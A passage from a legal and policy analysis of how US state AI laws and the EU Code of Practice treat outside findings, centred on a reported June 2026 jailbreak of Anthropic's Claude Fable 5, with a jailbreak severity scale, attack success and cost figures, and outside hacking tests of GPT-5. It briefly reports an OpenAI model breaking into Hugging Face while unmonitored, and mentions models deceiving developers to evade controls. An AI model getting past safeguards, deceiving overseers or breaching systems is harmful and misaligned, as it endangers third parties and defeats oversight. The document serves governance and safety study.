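Developers must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, but they have already made that decision for a model on sale. Both laws also require a transparency report, with a summary of the risk assessment, when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. An outside finding doesn't modify the model. If the developer retrains the model to resist the jailbreak, it may have to publish a new report, but probably not if it only puts a better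 filter in front of the model. A duty to revise the record would therefore come from the developer's response to the finding, and a developer that did nothing would not have to publish a new report.

The jailbreak also wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A threat-intelligence report about criminals using the model wouldn't normally qualify either, unless the attack it described was a catastrophe, which both laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

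Both laws require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A Californian developer can choose that schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. This is the most frequent regular deadline in either law, but it doesn't cover risks from customers' use of the models, and it requires developers to report assessments, not to carry them out.

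The word "any" before "criteria that trigger updates" suggests that a developer may have none. If it does have some, they concern updates to the Framework. Neither law requires them to include outside research, so an outside finding is a trigger only if the developer has made it one.

The state laws have one advantage over the EU Code for outside researchers. They require a developer to publish its Framework, while the Code lets it keep the conditions in its Model Report confidential. A university team can therefore check whether its result meets one of the Framework's criteria. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but has to explain in general terms what it has removed. Both laws also require the transparency report to include a way for the public to contact the developer. A researcher who uses it has no right to an answer, but can later show when the developer learned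 of the finding.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

Both states can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a voluntary promise to reassess a model becomes enforceable once the developer puts it in that framework.

Suppose one developer promises to retest its safeguards within 30 days of learning of a credible universal jailbreak, and another writes that it "may update its assessments as appropriate". A researcher emails both companies a jailbreak on 1 March, and by mid-April neither has done anything. The first has broken its Framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second's customers are no safer but it has probably complied with its own Framework.

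A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to delete its promise. The developer would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and both laws rely on embarrassment to discourage such changes. Anthropic argued shortly before SB 53 took effect that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. "Quietly" is fair, since the change must be published, but neither law requires the justification to be good. A developer could also drop the promise the day after a jailbreak appears and explain itself four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version remains binding until the developer replaces it. This seems the more sensible reading, since the developer has to publish the Framework it follows.

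New York's law makes it somewhat easier than California's to challenge a vague Framework. The state can penalise a developer that doesn't publish a "compliant document", and a compliant Framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer handles revisiting and updating it. "We update as appropriate" is hardly a detailed description. The developer could reply that it has no fixed criteria and therefore nothing to describe, but it would still have to explain how it decides when an update is appropriate. The same case would be harder to bring in California because SB 53 lacks the words "in detail".

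The ban on false statements may prove more useful for outside findings. Developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their Frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

The developer whose filters stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests made its original claim honestly, so the jailbreak doesn't turn that claim into a violation. But if the company repeats the figure in a new document after reading the university's paper, it can't claim good faith. If it repeats the figure without having read the paper, it may have acted in good faith, but it must also show that repeating the figure was reasonable. A court might well decide that a large AI company should check the recent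 literature before making a claim about catastrophic risk. The ban would then create a limited duty to look for new research each time the developer makes such a claim.

A developer can avoid this duty by saying less. It is also unclear whether the law covers an old claim left on a website, because it forbids making a misleading statement but doesn't expressly require anyone to correct one that has become misleading. The attorney general could argue that a company repeats a claim for as long as it shows that claim to customers, but the argument is weak for a document dated on release day.

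### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised

The laws depend on the developers' own promises, so the wording of those promises matters. The three companies differ in what would make them reopen a risk conclusion and in which of their documents the states can enforce.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and uses it both as its Framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its Framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

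In the newer document, OpenAI promises to update its reports on models covered by the EU AI Act and repeats the Code's trigger almost word for word. Its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. OpenAI leaves out the Code's example about outside developments, such as better test methods, but its list is not meant to be complete.

OpenAI may have unintentionally made its EU promise enforceable in California. SB 53 penalises a company for not complying with its own Framework, and OpenAI has put the promise in the document it designates as that Framework. If OpenAI ignored a finding that undermined the Model Report of a model sold in Europe, California's attorney general could argue that it had also broken Californian law. OpenAI would reply that the passage only describes its European obligations. That reply has some force, but SB 53 makes no exception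 for promises made with another law in mind.

OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, though it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. It will assess the Framework at least every 12 months. The factors it lists for that assessment include new safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry and new best practices, but not new attacks. Outside research can inform a reassessment, but OpenAI doesn't promise to start one because of it.

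OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the Framework and decide which are required. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must publish these changes within 30 days under its own rules, but it sets no deadline for updating a Model Report after an outside finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about models and the company's leadership decides.

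In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to that breach and to OpenAI's finding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Both were discoveries about OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

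Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anthropic's announcement of the Framework describes the risks it covers, its capability tiers, and how Anthropic protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and responds to incidents. The announcement doesn't mention what would prompt an update, though SB 53 requires the Framework to cover this.

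Anthropic's voluntary policy is better than the EU Code in one respect. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, including those that haven't changed. A model that went unchanged for a year would be reviewed at least twice, whereas the Code exempts such a model from its six-monthly update.

Anthropic also comes closer than OpenAI to a standing duty to look for new evidence. It promises to maintain protections that include bug bounties and threat intelligence "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It also promises, for certain models that it started using internally between two reports, to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable in light of "any noteworthy new information". Outside research could clearly count as such information, but this second promise applies only to decisions about internal use,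 not to public releases.

The company's experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Both must approve the report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The Trust can also request an outside review.

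A state probably can't enforce Anthropic's voluntary policy as its legal Framework. Anthropic maintains that the two are separate, and the laws probably require a developer to comply only with the Framework it publishes to satisfy them, leaving it free to set higher ambitions elsewhere. Otherwise companies would have good reason to stop publishing voluntary policies. But both laws define a Framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy fits that description quite well. An attorney general could therefore argue that a company can't take a document outside the law by calling it voluntary. The ban on false statements covers both documents in any case, so Anthropic can't lawfully claim to be following its voluntary policy if it isn't.

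Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company also commits to detecting when models reach these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", to preparing safeguards in advance, and to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". If an outside test showed that a model on sale had already reached one of these levels, the first two commitments would give the company a reason to reassess it. A jailbreak fits less well, because it changes how easily people can use a capability, not whether the model has it. None of these commitments mentions outside research or sets a deadline.

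A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but finds its new governance section thin. It notes that the Framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If Google DeepMind's staff decide both whether a model has reached a capability level and whether an outside result is credible, a researcher who disagrees has little recourse.

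Google DeepMind and Anthropic revise their documents more than once a year. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, never more than nine months apart, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A yearly review is therefore unlikely to make either company reassess sooner. OpenAI has been slower. It published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced a rewrite 16 months later. A yearly deadline may matter more for a company that works at that pace, or for one that loses interest in the subject.

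### Who decides what best practice is

Both state laws require a Framework to cover industry-consensus best practices, and the industry consists of the companies the laws regulate. Both legislatures acknowledged this when they listed, among their reasons for acting, that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise says that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to check whether they can use their existing frameworks.

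It makes sense to start from existing practice, because developers know the most about their models and a legislature can be fairly sure that what they already do is feasible. But if every leading developer waits six months to retest a model after a new jailbreak, then six months is the consensus. A developer that retests within a week gets no legal credit for it, and if the fastest companies slow down, the standard falls too. The EU Code ranks the state of the art above best practice, so a university can raise the standard without the industry's agreement. The state laws have no such higher level. They do mention national and international standards, which could come from outside the industry, but a developer only has to describe how it incorporates them.

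American courts faced a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale off New Jersey sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The masters of these two hadn't heard the forecasts because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could argue that it had done what most others did.

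The federal appeals court in New York held that the tugs were unseaworthy without a radio. Judge Learned Hand accepted that an industry's custom is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that an industry "never may set its own tests". Hand found no settled custom to overrule, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, but later courts have treated his broader statement as the rule.

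The case applies unusually well to outside research because the tugs lacked a way to receive warnings. Their captains didn't know a storm was coming, but that didn't excuse the owner, who could have cheaply given them the means to find out. A developer that employs nobody to read the jailbreak literature is in much the same position, and it couldn't defend itself simply by showing that its competitors don't read it either.

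That argument would work in a negligence lawsuit, where a judge or jury decides what reasonable care requires. It is harder to apply to the two statutes. A court applying SB 53 has to decide whether the developer published a proper Framework, followed it and told the truth about it. If the legislature chose "industry consensus" as the measure, a judge can't substitute a stricter one just because the industry is lax. Hand's reasoning would have fitted New York's original Act much better, because the Act's ban on "unreasonable risk" left the courts to decide what was reasonable, as they do when regulators demand "reasonable" data security.

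The *T.J. Hooper* ruling still matters in two places. The first is the exception for false statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer argued that nobody in the industry checks new research before repeating a safety claim, a court could answer that the whole industry should. The second is ordinary liability. Neither law lets victims sue over violations, but both leave duties under other laws in place. After an attack, injured people could sue the developer for negligence and cite the ruling if the developer relied on industry practice. They would still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their injuries, which is difficult when a criminal carried out the attack.

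### Enforcement in the two states

New York's amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law and issue rules. But under the final text, the attorney general pursues most penalties in court. The office itself can fine developers only for registration violations, for example $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure statement about ownership and contacts.

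The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would make models safer or developers more transparent. It could try to use this power to create the trigger for reassessment that the legislature left out, for instance by requiring every large developer to report, within 30 days of a credible universal jailbreak, whether its risk conclusion still stands and why. A developer might object that a duty to report can't include a duty to reassess, which appears nowhere in the Act. The office could avoid much of that objection by accepting "we have not looked" as an answer. Few companies would want to give that answer, so the rule would still encourage them to reassess. A rule requiring developers to retest or withdraw a model would be much harder to defend as a reporting requirement.

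California has no equivalent power. Its Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and can make rules about which federal reporting schemes developers may use instead. Its Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Neither can add a trigger for reassessment, so adding one would take a new law.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. If a court found that a developer had broken its promise to reassess five models, and counted each as a separate violation, it could impose up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. Under New York's original Act, the maximum would have been $130 million. That Act also expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction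 ordering the developer to act. The amended Act mentions only monetary penalties, although the attorney general may be able to seek an injunction under New York's general law against repeated illegal business conduct.

Outsiders rarely know whether a company has kept its promises. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Such an employee could therefore tell the state that the company received a jailbreak report and never did the promised retest. The RAISE Act has no such provisions of its own.

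California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026. The state's yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers begin in January 2027. They will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they won't show the public whether a particular developer ignored its own criteria. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

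## A reported jailbreak: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, after learning of a jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, so nobody had to decide whether the jailbreak undermined Anthropic's risk conclusion under the EU Code or met any test in California's SB 53. Enough information is public to work out what those laws would have required.

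### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

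According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the models, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 with its filters on performs about as well as Opus 4.8. A reliable way past the filters would therefore give the public something close to Mythos 5.

Anthropic published encouraging test results with the release. Outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that the participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple.

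However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. The company aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the national security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so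 it cut off everyone.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a way of prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic hadn't mentioned that code in its 12 June statement, which described only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

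### The comparison tests and the new filter

Anthropic defended itself mainly by reporting that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tried the exploit demonstration on at least eight models, and all of them could reproduce it, including its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique, because almost any good model can find an easy flaw. A test of whether the jailbreak was dangerous would have to use it on difficult code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it didn't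 mention such a test.

The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic, which called the behaviour routine defensive work that its filters block only out of caution. A few days later, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, which included exploit development among the activities with "a high potential for harm". Defenders do write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, so "routine" may be fair, but the filters still seem to have let through a kind of output that Anthropic meant them to catch.

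Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't say how much more often. At launch, the filters had triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The new filter is a slightly odd repair, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If the jailbreak was as harmless as Anthropic maintained, the filter mainly inconveniences programmers. It makes more sense if the technique might have worked on harder targets, or if the government wanted to see a repair before lifting the controls. Anthropic has since adjusted its filters again, and those on the next version, Fable 5.1, allow some vulnerability discovery.

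The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had made a number of commitments:

- A team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and researchers can submit jailbreaks through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.
- The company will start deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.
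- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

These commitments require Anthropic to investigate and to act, but the only deadline it set was "immediately". It didn't promise to reconsider its conclusion about a model's risk after a serious jailbreak, or to correct the documents that record that conclusion.

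### Whether one jailbreak was enough

Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

This argument is good against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, but weaker against a rule limited to models whose filters block unusually dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Few other products would have fallen under the narrower rule in June 2026. The letter gave no reasons, according to Anthropic, so it is unclear which rule the government had in mind.

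The government could also have cited uncertainty to justify the suspension. On 12 June it couldn't be sure how broadly Amazon's technique worked, and British testers had already made progress towards something broader. A three-week suspension is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a hospital network. But the same reasoning would justify a suspension after every credible report, and such reports are common. The government could instead have given Anthropic a few days to test and block the technique.

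The directive's coverage of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Anthropic had deliberately given that model to trusted partners without the cybersecurity filters, so a way past the filters on Fable 5 revealed nothing new about Mythos 5. The government may have been worried more broadly about foreigners using the underlying model, in which case the jailbreak prompted the order but was not the main reason for it. Some of the organisations that lost access had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in critical software.

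Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from Anthropic, including the contents of the letter, Amazon's findings, the comparison tests and the 99 percent block rate. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in all of this. Outsiders with Amazon's prompts could check the comparison fairly easily, because it used widely available models.

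Commentators criticised the government's method. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the government's new powers over releases as licensing in practice, although the president's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

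Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act at all. Anthropic did act on Amazon's finding, but it had little choice because its product was off the market. A researcher without the government's attention would have had much less influence.

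### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things:

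- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero.

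The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

People in software security rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a problem can never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first, a lesson the security industry took two decades to learn.

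A jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do at the time, which matters for reassessment. A flaw's basic CVSS score, by contrast, doesn't fall because another product has a similar flaw. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

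This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Its drawback as a legal trigger is that a developer that delayed a review for six months might find that competitors had caught up and the jailbreak no longer counted. It also measures only what one jailbreak adds. If every model on the market could help criminals break into hospitals, a jailbreak of any one of them would score zero even though hospitals would still be at risk.

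The scale now belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents Version 1.0, which keeps the four criteria under slightly different names and has the support of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported it on 10 November and likened it to CVSS. The framework is still preliminary, and the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The framework covers only cybersecurity, and the announcement doesn't tie any rating to a deadline for fixing a jailbreak or reviewing a model.

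### Scoring Amazon's finding

The July draft gives enough detail for a rough score.

| Criterion | Evidence | Rough score | What the assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | Zero | Whether to score what Amazon obtained or what the technique could obtain |
| Breadth | It worked on several vulnerabilities | Low, perhaps higher | Whether it would work on other code and other kinds of attack |
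| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but only one answer included exploit code | Medium | How much work an attacker would still have to do |
| Discoverability | Professional researchers found it, and Anthropic then described the general idea in public | Low to medium | Whether the public description is enough to reconstruct it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other three scores don't count. An assessor who thought the technique might work on harder code would give it at least a low score for capability gain, and the other three scores would then raise the total. The disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore about capability gain, the first row of the table.

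The draft's definition of capability gain refers to how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker. This wording favours scoring what Amazon obtained, which suits Anthropic. A fair assessor would probably want the technique tried on a few difficult targets before settling on a score of zero. If the technique found nothing in those targets that other models couldn't find, Anthropic's score would be hard to dispute.

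### Claims and established findings

Shortly after the launch, in the same week as Amazon's reported jailbreak, a hacker known as Pliny announced a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic argued that the posted material gave no meaningful help towards a sophisticated attack, and no universal jailbreak had been publicly confirmed.

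Anthropic played down both findings for much the same reason. In Amazon's case, it had reviewed the researchers' report and accepted that the technique worked, so only the importance of the bypass was in dispute. In Pliny's case, Anthropic denied that there was a jailbreak at all, and no independent tester had confirmed one.

A jailbreak counts as established only once someone other than its discoverer can repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers only "reproducible techniques" that unlock something the safeguards are meant to restrict. An alarming answer therefore isn't evidence of a jailbreak if the developer never intended to block it, as with a general explanation of how a famous computer virus worked. It also has to be clear that Fable 5 wrote the answer, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's filters catch. Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens, but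 a screenshot of the answer alone doesn't show which model wrote it.

An unverified post will seldom give a developer "reasonable grounds" under the EU Code. It can still be a reason to investigate, especially if it includes the prompts, because the developer can run them in an afternoon. If the prompts work, the finding is established and the developer has to consider how it affects the risk conclusion. If the developer never runs them, it can't convincingly argue later that the claim was unverified, since it could easily have checked.

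A post that reports a jailbreak without giving the prompts is harder to assess. Some researchers withhold the details so that criminals can't copy them, and others because they have little to show. The developer should at least ask for the details. If a researcher with a good record offers to demonstrate the method in private and the developer declines, a regulator could fairly treat the offer as part of the grounds for requiring a reassessment.

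### How often safeguards break

A single jailbreak is weaker evidence against a risk conclusion if jailbreaks are common and the developer has allowed for them. Even the newest models from leading companies break regularly under attack. The testing company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how likely one attack is to break a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and about 12 on Google's.

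The cost of a broad and reliable jailbreak varies much more. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
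|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields tested, $24 for cybersecurity |

This is the best outside support for Anthropic's claims about Fable 5. But FAR.AI published it on 29 July, so it probably tested the repaired filters rather than the ones Amazon got past. The estimates also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. With expert attackers, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold.

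Developers vary just as much in how they repair jailbreaks. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within three weeks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public method for bypassing the safeguards of an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts on the newer model.

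A finding undermines a developer's justification when it shows that attacks are much cheaper, broader or longer-lasting than the justification assumed. For example, if Anthropic's justification for Fable 5 relied on a universal jailbreak costing more than $14,000, and someone posted one on a public forum for free, that would clearly be material under the EU Code. The mere existence of a jailbreak can't be material, because a well-written justification already assumes that some attacks succeed.

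### What the EU Code and the state laws would have required

The EU Code already covered Fable 5 in June 2026, although the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. Under Measure 7.6, the question is whether Amazon's finding gave Anthropic reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting Fable 5's risks had been materially undermined. That justification is in a confidential Model Report, so the closest public substitute is Anthropic's description of its strategy, which aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring.

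Amazon's finding fits that strategy. The jailbreak was narrow, as far as anyone has shown, and Anthropic had said in advance that such jailbreaks would turn up. The finding therefore probably didn't meet the test, so Anthropic probably didn't have to update its Model Report early. Anthropic did need to check whether the jailbreak was as narrow as it looked, because it couldn't know whether its justification still held until it had compared Fable 5's results with those of other models. The Code's provisions on continuous assessment cover that kind of check, and Anthropic carried it out.

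The answer would change if the Model Report assumed that Fable 5's classifiers would work as well against people trying to evade them as they had in the hacking tests Anthropic reported at launch. Anthropic said the classifiers had kept the model from making "any progress" on those tests, but nobody had tried to evade the safeguards. One working exploit would contradict the assumption. The justification might still hold, since other models could write the same exploit, but Anthropic would have to record that reason in place of the old one.

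The case for reassessing risk would be much clearer if the UK AI Security Institute finished its universal jailbreak. Anthropic had allowed for a universal jailbreak as long as it took a lot of effort to develop and the company could detect its use. If the institute completed one after a few more weeks of work, both assumptions would be in doubt. Anthropic knew about the partial result on release day, so the original risk conclusion already took it into account. An AI Office official reading the Model Report might still ask why Anthropic hadn't waited for the institute to finish.

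The new filter wouldn't by itself have required an early update to the Model Report either. It leaves the report out of date in one respect, but a stronger filter doesn't undermine the case for accepting the risks. Anthropic should still be able to show the AI Office why it concluded that Amazon's finding changed nothing.

The finding almost certainly triggered no obligations under SB 53, which was already in force. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic only added a filter, so it probably owed neither an incident report nor a new transparency report. Its own Framework could have required a review only if Anthropic had made outside jailbreaks a reason for one. The ban on false statements wouldn't have helped the attorney general much, because Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak remained true, and it had disclosed the British institute's progress. A company that hadn't disclosed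 this would have been in a weaker position.

New York's amended RAISE Act would have given the same result if it had been in force. The original version might not have, because its 72-hour reporting duty also covered failed controls that increased the risk of critical harm. Anthropic would have argued that a jailbreak other models can match doesn't increase the risk. It had reached that view by the evening of 12 June, but it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have had to make the reporting decision before most of that review was done.

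## Outside test results that contradict or outdate a developer's own

Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a new filter. When an outsider shows that a model can do more than its developer recorded, a filter may reduce the danger, but it leaves in place the wrong estimate and any conclusion the developer drew from it.

### GPT-5 in another company's hacking tool

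OpenAI rated GPT-5 below its "High" threshold for cyber risk when it released the model in August 2025. The reasoning version did slightly worse than its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag tests, where the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. It also failed to complete any simulated network attack unaided.

XBOW, which sells businesses automated hacking tests of their own systems, then tried GPT-5 in its product. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, describe a platform with hacking tools built for language models, a team of agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. The platform passed 55 percent of an internal benchmark with its previous combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, and 79 percent with GPT-5. It also broke into nearly twice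 as many real targets in the same time with GPT-5.

XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its platform matters, but these figures compare different models on the same platform, not GPT-5 with and without it, so they don't quite show that. They suggest that OpenAI's tests missed a large difference between GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 about level with o3, which XBOW had found to be of little use.

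Another outside tester, the security company Irregular, was less impressed. It evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI and found the model smarter than earlier ones but not yet a dependable offensive tool. Both testers may be right, because a model that is unreliable on its own can still work well as part of a larger system.

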